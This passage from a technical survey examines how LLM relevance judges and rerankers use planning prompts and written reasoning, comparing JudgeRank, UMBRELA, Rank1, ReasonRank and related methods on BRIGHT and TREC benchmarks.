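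2. **Document analysis.** For each passage, the model lists the sentences that help answer the query and briefly explains how they help. If the passage does not help, the model explains why not.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the query, the passage and both analyses, and answers "Yes" or "No".

The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of the two answers, the same calculation that other rerankers use for "true" and "false". By default, Niu and colleagues multiply this score by 100 and add the passage's BM25 score.

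The JudgeRank paper tested its method on BRIGHT, a set of 1,398 queries that require reasoning, not just word matching, to find the right passage. The initial BM25 search, using queries expanded by GPT-4, had an nDCG@10 of 26.5. JudgeRank raised this to 30.1 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 34.0 with 70 billion parameters and 34.4 with 405 billion. RankZephyr, a listwise reranker that writes no analysis, reached 27.3.

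The reranker comparison involves different models and training, so it provides little evidence about the value of the analyses. Niu and colleagues ran a better test by removing both analyses and keeping the verdict prompt. The version with the analyses consistently did better on BRIGHT, but the test doesn't show which analysis helped. On BEIR, they kept only the query analysis to save computation. JudgeRank then averaged 51.1, close to the 50.4 and 51.9 of two trained rerankers, but this provides no evidence about the document analysis.

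In one BRIGHT query, someone asked why licking a 9-volt battery produces a taste. The first search ranked a passage about how neurons respond to stimuli 91st. JudgeRank scored it 0.978 and moved it to first. The document analysis listed three points about stimuli and neurons, and the model concluded that the passage explained the battery's taste.

None of the three points mentions taste or batteries. The model inferred that connection, and because it listed its evidence first, a reader can separate the inference from the evidence in the passage. But the first point paraphrases the passage instead of copying it, so the reader has to compare meanings as well as words.

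Both analyses also leave out the part of the final score that comes from word matching (BM25). For the battery passage, this part was 42.6 out of a total of 97.8 + 42.6 = 140.4, or nearly a third.

### A plan with no written reasoning

The UMBRELA prompt has a more detailed plan than the pre-filtering prompt, but the model does not write out its reasoning. Upadhyay and colleagues adapted it from work by Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft Bing. After defining the four grades, the prompt lists these steps:

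1. Consider the intent behind the search.
2. Measure how well the passage matches a likely intent.
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is.
4. Weigh these aspects and decide on a final score.

It then includes an instruction to give the score without any reasoning, so a reader sees one integer and no separate assessment of match or trustworthiness. GPT-4o does not write a reasoning trace, so the reader cannot tell from its reply whether it followed the steps. A model trained to reason could work through them in its trace.

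The trustworthiness step matters because the TREC grades don't mention trustworthiness. A model that followed the plan could lower the score of a passage that answers the query exactly but looks unreliable, while a human assessor applying the TREC definitions would give the passage a 3. Without a separate trustworthiness score, nobody can tell how often this happens.

GPT-4o's grades matched the human assessors' on roughly 75% of the passages the assessors had graded 0, 50% of those graded 1, 30% of those graded 2 and 45% of those graded 3. To understand the disagreements, Upadhyay and colleagues had to read the passages themselves. One query was about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, and the passage described a mask that keeps a sleeper's airways open. They agreed with the model's lower grade because the passage never defined the term. The model may have graded it low for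 the same reason, but it output no rationale to compare with theirs.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the prompt as a whole, so the close match between its system rankings and the human ones isn't evidence that the steps helped. The match could be due to the grade definitions or to GPT-4o itself.

Some researchers use the same plan without having the model write anything, even a score. In *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used the UMBRELA prompt to recommend places such as hotels and restaurants. They turned the logits of the possible grades into probabilities and used these to calculate the average grade. If the probabilities of grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3.

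### One grade for each criterion

UMBRELA's steps are hidden because the model does them all in one call. Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Best in Tau@LLMJudge*, made a separate call for each of four criteria:

- **Exactness:** how precisely the passage answers the query.
- **Coverage:** how much of the passage is about the query and related topics.
- **Topicality:** whether the passage is about the subject of the whole query, not just one word of it.
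- **Contextual fit:** whether the passage provides relevant background.

The model grades each criterion from 0 to 3 without giving a reason. In the main version, called Four Prompts, it then receives the query, the passage and the four grades, and chooses a final label. In another version, a program adds up the grades. A total of 0 to 4 becomes a label of 0, 5 or 6 becomes 1, 7 to 9 becomes 2, and 10 to 12 becomes 3.

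The two versions can disagree. For the query "dog age by teeth", Farzi and Dietz give the example of a passage about when puppies get their first and permanent teeth. The model gave it 2 for exactness, 2 for coverage, 3 for topicality and 3 for contextual fit. In the final call it chose a label of 2, the same as the human label. But the grades add up to 10, so the summing program would have assigned a 3.

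This label is correct, but the four grades do not fully explain it. The final call includes the passage again, and the model can depart from the grades for unstated reasons. With the summing program, anyone can recompute the label.

Farzi and Dietz ran both versions on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and entered them in the 2024 LLMJudge challenge, in which teams used LLMs to predict human labels for 7,224 passages from TREC's 2023 data.

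| Method | Kendall's tau for system rankings | Cohen's kappa for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four grades, model chooses the label | 0.948 | 0.183 |
| Four grades, program adds them up | 0.930 | 0.209 |
| Entry with the highest kappa | 0.901 | 0.286 |

Four Prompts had the highest tau in the challenge, but its individual labels often differed from the human ones. Adding up the grades gave a slightly lower tau and a slightly higher kappa. The summing version is probably the better choice for explaining a single label, since it agreed with people more often and readers can inspect its last step.

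Farzi and Dietz also tried a branching plan in which the model first answered whether the passage contained an answer to the query. After a "Yes", it graded exactness and coverage and could choose only a relevance score of 2 or 3. After a "No", it graded topicality and contextual fit and could choose only 0 or 1. This version had a tau of 0.896 and a kappa of 0.196. The later grades cannot correct a wrong first answer, because that answer rules out half of the scale.

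In these experiments, the program assigned a label of 0 if a passage was too long for the computer's memory or if the program could not find a valid grade in the model's reply. The results do not distinguish these passages from ones the model found irrelevant.

### A rubric induced from human labels

In the designs so far, either researchers or the scoring model decided what to look for. Dewan and colleagues had a different model work this out from examples. Their method, TRUE, has four steps:

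1. Sample pairs of queries and passages, with equal numbers for each human label.
2. Have OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, generate reasons for the labels.
3. Feed the reasons back to o1 to extract rules for each label, and repeat until the rubric is clear enough. Dewan and colleagues used three rounds.
4. Give the finished rubric to another model, which uses it to label new passages.

The rubric covers intent alignment, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. It is based on reasons that o1 generated for labels human assessors had already assigned, and the assessors may have had other reasons. If o1 misidentifies why assessors gave a passage a 2, the scoring model will consistently apply the wrong rule.

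Dewan and colleagues compared two ways of using the rubric, in which the model either assigns a label directly or reasons through the five dimensions first. The table gives Kendall's tau between system rankings based on the model's labels and those based on human labels, with UMBRELA for comparison.

| Model | Data | Rubric, label only | Rubric, reasoning first | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TREC 2019 | 0.921 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
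| Llama 3 8B | TREC 2020 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Llama 3 8B | LLMJudge | 0.556 | 0.701 | 0.931 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TREC 2019 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TREC 2020 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLMJudge | 0.845 | 0.849 | 0.946 |

Reasoning made the biggest difference for the 8B model on LLMJudge, where it raised tau from 0.556 to 0.701. The 70B model gained only 0.004 on the same data. The LLMJudge ranking has 35 systems, or 595 pairs, so a gain of 0.004 means about one more pair was in the right order.

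Dewan and colleagues conclude that reasoning noticeably helps smaller models and has little effect on large ones. The evidence on smaller models is mixed. Reasoning lowered the 8B model's tau on the 2019 data. On LLMJudge, the same model did much better with UMBRELA, which uses neither a rubric nor written reasoning. The gain from 0.556 to 0.701 looks more like reasoning partly making up for a prompt that worked badly on this data than a general benefit of reasoning.

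The effect of reasoning also depends on the measure used to rank the systems. Dewan and colleagues also ranked them by mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on how high each system places its first relevant result. On that measure, reasoning lowered the correlation between the 8B model's ranking and the human ranking on LLMJudge from 0.367 to 0.300.

### Who writes the plan, and what a reader can check

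| Design | Who writes the plan | What the model writes before the final score | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Researchers | A rationale | Whether the rationale is correct about the passage |
| BIRCO, criteria then score | The scoring model, for each query | Criteria and their application | Whether the criteria fit the query and the passage meets them |
| JudgeRank | Researchers | An analysis of the query and a list of helpful sentences | Whether the sentences are in the passage and help answer the query |
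| UMBRELA | Researchers | Nothing | The score alone |
| Four grades, added up | Researchers | A grade for each criterion | The grades and the arithmetic |
| TRUE, reasoning first | Another model, from labelled examples | Reasoning on five dimensions | The rubric, and the reasoning about each passage |

A fixed plan is easiest to review because people need to check it only once, but the same criteria then apply to every query. Trustworthiness, for example, matters a lot for a question about drug doses but hardly at all for one about a half-remembered novel. Criteria written for each query can account for this, but someone has to review them for each query. TRUE's rubric is fixed once o1 has produced it, so people can correct it before the scoring model uses it.

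More detailed output also makes disagreements easier to locate. If UMBRELA gives the rice passage a 2, a reader who expected a 1 can only disagree with the number. But if the passage gets a 2 because the model graded it 3 for topicality and 2 for exactness, the reader can dispute the exactness grade, since the passage doesn't answer the question at all.

Grading criteria in separate calls also makes it harder for a model to fit its reasoning to a score it is already likely to give. In Farzi and Dietz's method, the model grades each of four criteria without seeing the other grades or the final label, although its overall assessment of the passage could still affect all four grades.

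Adding up the grades goes further, because a program computes the label from them alone. "The label is 3 because the grades add up to 10" is a faithful explanation of that last step. It does not explain why the model gave the puppy passage a 2 for exactness, because the model assigned each of the four grades directly, without a rationale.

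## Does reasoning first make the score more accurate?

For rerankers that judge one passage at a time, writing out reasoning before the score usually makes the ranking worse, typically by 2 to 5 points of nDCG@10. For rerankers that compare a whole list, reasoning seems to improve the ranking by about 2 points on hard queries. Its effect on written grades is less clear, partly because some of the human labels used to check them are wrong.

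The planning prompts often differed from the alternatives in several ways. Most of the experiments below come closer to changing only whether the model reasons.

### The same training data with and without reasoning

In 2025, Weller and colleagues released Rank1, a pointwise reranker that writes a reasoning trace and then answers "true" or "false". They trained it on about 386,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing searches, with traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Rank1 did well on hard queries. *TFRank* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version scored 18.5 on BRIGHT when it reranked results from a plain BM25 search, compared with 17.0 for GPT-4 reranking whole lists. But Rank1, unlike GPT-4, was trained for the task, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

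Jedidi and colleagues ran the missing comparison by training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Rank1's data, once with the reasoning traces and once with only the labels. In both versions, the score came from the logits for "true" and "false". They also tested the reasoning version without reasoning, by filling in the trace with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model had to answer immediately.

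| Model size | Test data | Trained without reasoning | Trained to reason | Trained to reason, then switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| 3B | MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 1.5B | BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The MS MARCO figures are averages over the TREC data from 2019 to 2023. The version trained without reasoning did better in every year at every model size. BRIGHT had some exceptions, with the two smaller models doing better with reasoning on several of its 12 tasks, including psychology and Stack Overflow questions. The 7B model did better with reasoning only on a set of competition maths problems, where it scored 5.9 with reasoning and 4.6 without.

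BRIGHT scores depend heavily on the first search, so they are hard to compare across papers. Jedidi and colleagues started from a search that already scored 27.0, stronger than plain BM25. Their two smaller rerankers therefore made the ranking worse, with or without reasoning. Their 7B reranker raised the score by 4.0 points without reasoning but by only 0.8 with reasoning.

Switching off the 7B model's reasoning at test time recovered nearly all of its loss on BRIGHT, so most of that loss came from writing the reasoning trace. On MS MARCO, switching it off recovered only 1.4 of the 5.0 points lost, so learning to reason seems to have also made the model worse at scoring directly on that dataset.

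### Scores pushed to the extremes

Jedidi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to polarisation, meaning that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1. On the 2019 data, the 7B model that doesn't reason gave about 70% of its scores below 0.1, 11.4% between 0.1 and 0.9, and 19.7% above 0.9. The 7B reasoning model had a similar share below 0.1, but 29.0% above 0.9 and almost none in between. When they switched off its reasoning, 21.4% of its scores fell in the middle range.

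One of their examples shows how this happens. The query was "how to help a jammed finger", and the passage compared jammed and broken fingers, mentioning that a splint may help with both. In its trace, the model called the passage "somewhat relevant" because it gave only one treatment. It then concluded that the answer was "true", because the question was whether the passage was relevant, not whether it was complete. It gave the passage a score of 0.999, while the model trained without reasoning gave it 0.374.

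The reasoning trace described partial relevance quite well, but the model had to end with "true" or "false". Once it had written that the answer was true, the logits for those two words mostly reflected that conclusion.

An invented example with three passages shows what this does to a ranking. The query is again "can I freeze cooked rice".

| Passage | Human grade | Direct score | Score after reasoning |
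|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice for up to six months." | 3 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| "Thaw frozen cooked rice overnight before reheating it." | 2 | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in a refrigerator." | 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

The direct scores rank the passages correctly, giving an nDCG@10 of 100. After reasoning, the first two passages tie, so their order depends on something unrelated to relevance. If the thawing passage ends up first, the sum is 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39. The ideal sum is 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76, so nDCG@10 falls to 92.

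Yet the reasoning model classifies these passages better. If grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant and the cut-off is 0.5, it classifies all three correctly, while the direct model gets the thawing passage wrong. Jedidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The 7B model had a higher F1 score with reasoning on than with it off on four of the five TREC sets, but ranked passages worse on average.

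Polarisation is only part of the explanation. The model trained without reasoning had a higher F1 than the reasoning model on all five sets, so reasoning also led to more wrong decisions about which passages were relevant.

One remedy is to sample several traces and average the scores. With eight traces per passage, about 20% of the scores moved into the middle range, and nDCG@10 rose from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. Both figures were still below those of the model trained to score without reasoning. Averaging also makes the score harder to explain, because it comes from eight rationales that may disagree.

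### Attempts to close the gap

Small models or poor training could explain these results. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such explanations on pointwise rerankers with up to 32 billion parameters.

Direct scoring usually did better regardless of model size. Seven Qwen models were trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and tested on three datasets, and direct scoring did better in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, which scored 22.6 with reasoning and 22.1 without. Among the six models with at least 7 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the score by an average of 3.9 points on TREC 2019 and 4.4 on TREC 2020, but only 1.5 on BRIGHT. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with losses of 6.5, 9.0 and 1.3 points.

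More training data didn't help reasoning either. With 10,000 examples, Qwen3-8B did better on BRIGHT when it reasoned first, but direct scoring overtook reasoning as the number of examples grew.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether better rationales would help. They replaced DeepSeek-R1's traces with longer, more structured ones from Gemini-3-Pro, which human annotators preferred in 70% of 200 sampled cases. For example, one query was about the share of disability claims approved after a hearing, but the passage gave the approval rate for first applications. DeepSeek-R1's trace identified the mismatch, but it rambled and drew on outside knowledge. Gemini's trace explained that the topic matched but the stage of the process did not. Still, models trained on Gemini's traces ranked passages worse than direct scorers in all 21 comparisons, and often worse than models trained on DeepSeek-R1's,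 so the rationales people prefer may not improve ranking.

Chen and colleagues then tried three changes aimed at specific causes:

- **Reinforcement learning:** the model writes several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Here, 80% of the reward was for the correct label and the rest was for the right format.
- **A separate scorer:** one model writes the rationale, and a second reads the query, passage and rationale and gives only the score.
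- **Graded labels:** the model learns to give a grade from 0 to 4 as well as "true" or "false". Half of the final score comes from the average grade, weighted by probability and divided by 4, and half from the probability of "true". If these are 2.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The table gives nDCG@10 for Qwen3-14B.

| Version | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 69.9 | 68.5 |
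| Reasoning first, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| Reasoning first, Gemini traces | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Reasoning first, reinforcement learning | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning first, separate scorer | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Direct scoring, graded labels | 73.3 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning first, graded labels | 70.7 | 66.1 |

Reinforcement learning brought reasoning closest to direct scoring. Across three model sizes and three datasets, classification accuracy reached the level of direct scoring in eight of nine cases, but ranking still trailed in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues trained the direct 14B scorer three times with different random seeds, its results on TREC 2019 had a standard deviation of 1.74 points. Chance is less likely to explain why ranking trailed in all nine cases.

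The graded labels let a model rate a passage as partly relevant, so they should have helped most if polarisation were the main problem. They did help the reasoning models, and the 14B version beat the ordinary direct scorer on TREC 2019. But they also improved direct scoring, which stayed ahead by 2.0 to 11.3 points on the two TREC sets, depending on the model's size.

### A graded signal passed through text

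Chen and colleagues propose that the loss comes from the text of the rationale. Before an LLM writes anything, its internal state can represent fine differences in relevance, but a rationale has to express relevance in words, and there are only so many ways to say "somewhat relevant". Losing this detail may not change a yes-or-no decision, which depends only on which side of a threshold the passage falls. It matters more for ranking, which depends on small differences between similar passages that the rationale may leave out.

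One test of this used Qwen3-8B, trained to write the label, then a rationale, then the label again. The two labels always matched, but their logits differed, so each position gave a separate ranking.

| Position of the label | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rationale | 72.7 | 69.2 | 22.0 |
| After the rationale | 68.2 | 66.0 | 19.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that passing the signal through the rationale weakened it. But the model could also have copied the second label from the first, which would push the second label's probability towards 0 or 1 even if the rationale had no effect. A control with the two labels side by side could distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

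The theory behind the proposal also has a gap. Chen and colleagues compare it to the data-processing inequality. Under this result from information theory, if a signal reaches the output only through an intermediate step, the output cannot contain more information about the signal than that step does. A reranker that reasons first does not meet this condition, because it can still draw on the passage when it produces the score. The fine detail is therefore still available in principle, though the experiments suggest that models trained this way make poor use of it.

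Chen and colleagues describe their explanation as heuristic and admit several limits. They could not fully separate the effect of reasoning from the length and style of the rationales. They always read the score at one fixed position, and did not test designs that let the scorer draw more freely on earlier internal states. They also did not try training objectives that reward the ranking itself. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct labels, so it isn't surprising that labels improved more than rankings.

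### Learning from reasoning without writing it

TFRank is a family of small pointwise rerankers that learn from written reasoning but normally skip it when they score. Fan and colleagues trained the models to turn the reasoning on or off according to a switch in the prompt. They also trained them with graded labels and on pairwise and listwise tasks. The table gives BRIGHT results for the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

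| Training | Trace at test time | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 7.7 |
| Full training | Off | 18.3 |
| Full training | On | 9.5 |
| Full training without reasoning examples | Off | 16.3 |

Training on the reasoning examples added 2.0 points, but having the model write the trace at test time subtracted 8.8. Fan and colleagues also found, as Jedidi and colleagues had, that the scores were more concentrated when the model wrote the trace.

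The size of the loss probably depends a lot on the size of the model, since a model this small writes poor reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reasoning also lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score on BRIGHT by 7.3 points, but lowered the 32B version's by only 1.6. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

TFRank's training examples contained reasons, but for a new passage the model outputs an answer such as "yes (4)" without an explanation.

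### Models without special training

Most people who ask an LLM for relevance scores prompt a general-purpose model instead of training a reranker. Chen and colleagues tested this approach too, asking for a concise reason before the answer in one prompt and for only the answer in another. They still took the score from the logits. The table shows four of the six models they could compare.

| Model | BRIGHT, direct | BRIGHT, reason first | TREC 2019, direct | TREC 2019, reason first |
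|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.1 | 15.3 | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.3 | 17.7 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8 | 16.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.4 | 17.2 | 67.7 | 58.5 |

Across six models and three datasets, asking for a reason first lowered nDCG@10 in 14 of 18 cases, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The gains were all in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B had the largest losses, including 13.3 points on TREC 2020. In arithmetic, by contrast, chain-of-thought prompting helped large models most. The losses fit the BIRCO results, where working through criteria also hurt the ranking.

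Some models, however, can't easily score directly. Qwen3-0.6B did not follow the instruction to give only an answer, but it managed the task when allowed to reason first.

How much reasoning hurts accuracy also depends on how the score is read. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four LLM judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a prompt. In one setting, where the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, they compared taking the most likely score with averaging all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities.

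On one set of human preferences, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for averaged scores, but by only 1.4 for the most likely score. GPT-4o's most likely score was slightly more accurate with an explanation (85.1%) than without one (84.0%). Explanations concentrated the judges' probabilities on a single score, which left less information for averaging to use. In GPT-4o, the spread of the probabilities was less than half as wide with an explanation as without one.

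Across the two settings in which judges gave scores, averaging worked better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. When judges named the better answer directly, explanations mostly helped. Without explanations, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one test. GPT-4o was a partial exception, doing better without an explanation on one of the two tests.

These tasks are not relevance judgements, but the same mechanism should apply. Reasoning can do less harm to a method that uses only the written grade, such as UMBRELA, than to one that ranks passages by probability.

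### Higher grades from GPT-5.1

In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1 write grades from 0 to 3 for the TREC 2019 passages, once with reasoning turned off and once with high reasoning effort. Human assessors gave an average grade of 0.79, while the model averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, also gave higher grades when it reasoned more.

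Measured against the human labels, reasoning made GPT-5.1 overrate passages more. Benescu and de Jong argue that many of those labels are wrong. They examined 94 passages that the assessors had graded 0 and the reasoning model had graded 3, and judged the model right about 89 of them. Without reasoning, there were about half as many such passages. One query was about the difference between two McDonald's burgers, the McDouble and the double cheeseburger. The assessors gave a 0 to a passage that answers the question by explaining that one has a single slice of cheese instead of two.

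Other cases are less convincing. For the query "example of monotonic function", the model gave a 3 to a passage about a share that had "grown steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. The share is arguably an example of a monotonic function, but the passage is hardly dedicated to the query.

The 94 cases also explain little of the overall difference. The average difference of 0.44 between the reasoning model and the assessors amounts to about 4,070 grade points over 9,260 passages, and the 94 cases account for 282 of these, or 7%. Most of the difference came from smaller disagreements, such as a 1 instead of a 0, which Benescu and de Jong did not check. They recommend that trained annotators compare the labels with the model's grades, and say their results don't settle which is better. They also did not measure how well the model ranks passages when it reasons first, and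 a model that raises all its grades can still rank passages well.

### Comparing a whole list

Reasoning looks more useful when the model sees several passages at once. REARANK, a listwise reranker with 7 billion parameters, learned to reason through reinforcement learning on only 179 labelled examples. *ReasonRank* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Rank1 on BRIGHT, where both reranked the results of a first search that scored 30.6. REARANK raised the score to 31.8, while Rank1 of the same size lowered it to 27.2. The paper's own listwise reranker, also called ReasonRank, reached 35.7.

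Those models differ in training as well as in how they judge passages, but Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used the same data to train versions of the 7B ReasonRank that output only the ranking. Training had two stages, imitation of DeepSeek-R1's output and then reinforcement learning.

| Training | Ranking only | Reasoning, then ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 32.96 | 33.15 |
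| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 33.60 | 35.74 |

Reasoning added only 0.2 points after imitation alone, but 2.1 points after a second stage of training that rewarded the order of the passages. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded only correct labels, so the difference between pointwise and listwise results may partly reflect the different rewards.

It is also plausible that reasoning helps listwise models more, because a pointwise model has to turn "somewhat relevant" into a score that is consistent with scores it has never seen, whereas a listwise model can write that one passage answers the question and another only implies the answer, then order them accordingly. In the rice example, a listwise model would not need to call both passages "true".

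The evidence is mixed. *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026; also titled *The Overthinking Predicament*) tested pointwise and listwise rerankers under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, reasoning helped listwise rerankers on data similar to their training data, but made results more variable and worsened generalisation to new kinds of data.

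Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help either. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports that a listwise reranker's average response grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens on TREC 2020 while nDCG@10 stayed around 64.2. This compares long traces with shorter ones, so it doesn't show whether a short trace is better than none.

The most recent result, from November 2026, combines reasoning with a fine-grained score. In *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), one model reads the query and up to 50 passages and writes a reasoning trace. A second model reads the query, passages and trace. While it processes the trace, the system measures its attention weights, which are numbers that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. A passage's score is the total weight that two selected parts of the network give it, so the model never has to output a verdict.

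With 4-billion-parameter models, this method averaged 82.2 over nine question-answering datasets. A similar reranker that measured attention from the question instead of the trace averaged 80.3. The comparison isn't perfect because the reasoning version uses two models and the other uses one, but it suggests that written reasoning can contain useful information about relevance, and that much of the loss in pointwise rerankers comes from how they turn that reasoning into a score.

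The Re3Rank traces may not work as explanations. Training rewards them only for improving the ranking. Yan and colleagues did not check whether the traces were correct, and they warn that there is no guarantee people can read them.

### Easy and hard queries

The case for reasoning is strongest when judging relevance requires inference, as on BRIGHT. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reasoning lowered trained models' accuracy less on BRIGHT than on ordinary web searches. Among listwise rerankers, ReasonRank clearly led on BRIGHT, but on seven simpler BEIR datasets its 7B version averaged 54.4, barely above the 54.1 of RankZephyr, which doesn't reason.

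Studies of other kinds of judgement have found similar results. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped LLM judges of maths and code, where they had to check intermediate steps. On factual questions, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed, and in some cases reasoning made the verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Relevance judgements can also resemble the maths tasks, such as deciding whether a theorem helps with a proof.

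Even when reasoning improves decisions on average, it may make fine distinctions less reliable. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning raised the average accuracy of models that detect unsafe or hallucinated text, but made them poorly suited to uses that require very few false alarms. Keeping false alarms that low depends on finely ordered scores, as ranking does.

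### The price of an explanation

A pointwise reranker does about 2 to 5 points worse on ordinary searches when it writes a rationale before the score, and the loss is probably smaller on hard searches. That is a large loss for text that most searchers will never read. Writing a separate rationale for every passage also takes far more computation.

Asking for the explanation after the score avoids most of this loss of accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' two-label experiment, the model that wrote the label before the rationale reached 72.7, 69.2 and 22.0 on the three datasets. Their direct scorer of the same size reached 71.2, 69.1 and 23.5, so training a model to write a rationale after the score did not clearly reduce accuracy. The drawback is that a rationale written after the score cannot have produced it.

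A listwise reranker can reason first without losing accuracy, at least on hard queries and with the right training. It also takes less compute than reasoning about each passage separately. ReasonRank was 2 to 2.7 times as fast as Rank1 because it writes one reasoning trace for up to 20 passages. But that trace explains the order of the whole list and may mention some passages only briefly or not at all, so a reader might not learn why a particular passage came 14th.

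Any loss of accuracy from reasoning before giving a written grade is probably small, but nobody has measured it well. The GPT-5.1 experiment shows that reasoning changes the grades, but not that it makes them worse. An assessor who needs a reason for each label can reasonably ask for one first, if someone checks a sample of the grades for overrating.

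## Do stated reasons prevent hallucinated judgements?

Asking for a reason may prevent some hallucinated judgements, but the evidence is limited. In the closest comparison, four of five large models gave fewer unsupported "relevant" labels when they wrote an explanation first. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

### How a reason could help or mislead

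A model that has to name the text supporting its score for the rice passage may look for advice about freezing, find none, write "The passage does not mention freezing" and give a 1. A prompt that asks only for a number doesn't require this search. If the model gives a 3 instead, readers can compare its reason with the passage and see that the support is missing.

However, an LLM can write a fluent reason for almost any score. Here are two invented replies about the rice passage:

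| Reason | Score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The passage recommends freezing cooked rice in portions." | 3 | The model made up the advice |
| "Rice that keeps for days in a refrigerator will keep longer in a freezer, so the passage answers the query." | 2 | The model supplied the answer from general knowledge |

Anyone who reads the passage will catch the made-up advice. The freezer inference is harder to catch because it describes the passage correctly and its conclusion is true. But the passage doesn't state that conclusion, so the right grade is still 1. Either reason makes a high score more likely if the model writes it before the score.

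Models seem to make unwarranted inferences even when they don't write out their reasoning. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* compared UMBRELA's labels with those of NIST assessors. The LLM and the assessors each sometimes drew inferences that the other did not, but the LLM more often drew ones that people would consider unwarranted. UMBRELA's prompt forbids written reasoning, so the researchers had to work out from the labels what the model had inferred. A written rationale might have revealed these inferences, even if it didn't prevent them.

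### Passages that repeat the query

The comparison of five large models comes from Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They tested nine models, now several generations old, on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC data, using three prompts:

- **Number only:** the prompt defines the four grades and forbids an explanation.
- **Explanation first:** the prompt casts the model as an expert judge, who should use "internal knowledge and simple commonsense reasoning", explain the relevance and then give a grade.
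- **Plan without reasoning:** the prompt lists steps much like UMBRELA's and asks for scores for match, trustworthiness and overall relevance, with no written reasoning.

The table covers the five best models. It gives the share of their "relevant" labels (grades 2 and 3) that human assessors agreed with.

| Model | Number only | Explanation first | Plan without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 58% | 44% |
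| Command-R+ | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 65% | 63% |

Asking the model to explain before scoring worked better than the number-only prompt for every model except GPT-4o, whose "relevant" labels were already the most reliable. The planning prompt also contains extra instructions but mostly did worse than the number-only prompt, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the gain.

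GPT-4 changed the most, labelling 53% of the passages relevant with the number-only prompt and 31% when it explained first. The human assessors labelled 33% relevant. These figures imply that GPT-4 wrongly accepted about 23 of every 100 passages with the number-only prompt and about 10 when it explained first, but its wrong rejections rose from about 4 to about 12. It made fewer mistakes overall when it explained first, but some of the drop in unsupported labels came from labelling fewer passages relevant.

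The wording of the prompts makes it hard to attribute any improvement to the explanation. A model told to act as an expert and verify relevance might be stricter even without writing an explanation. But telling a model to use its internal knowledge could encourage the freezer inference, so a prompt that confined the model to the passage might work better.

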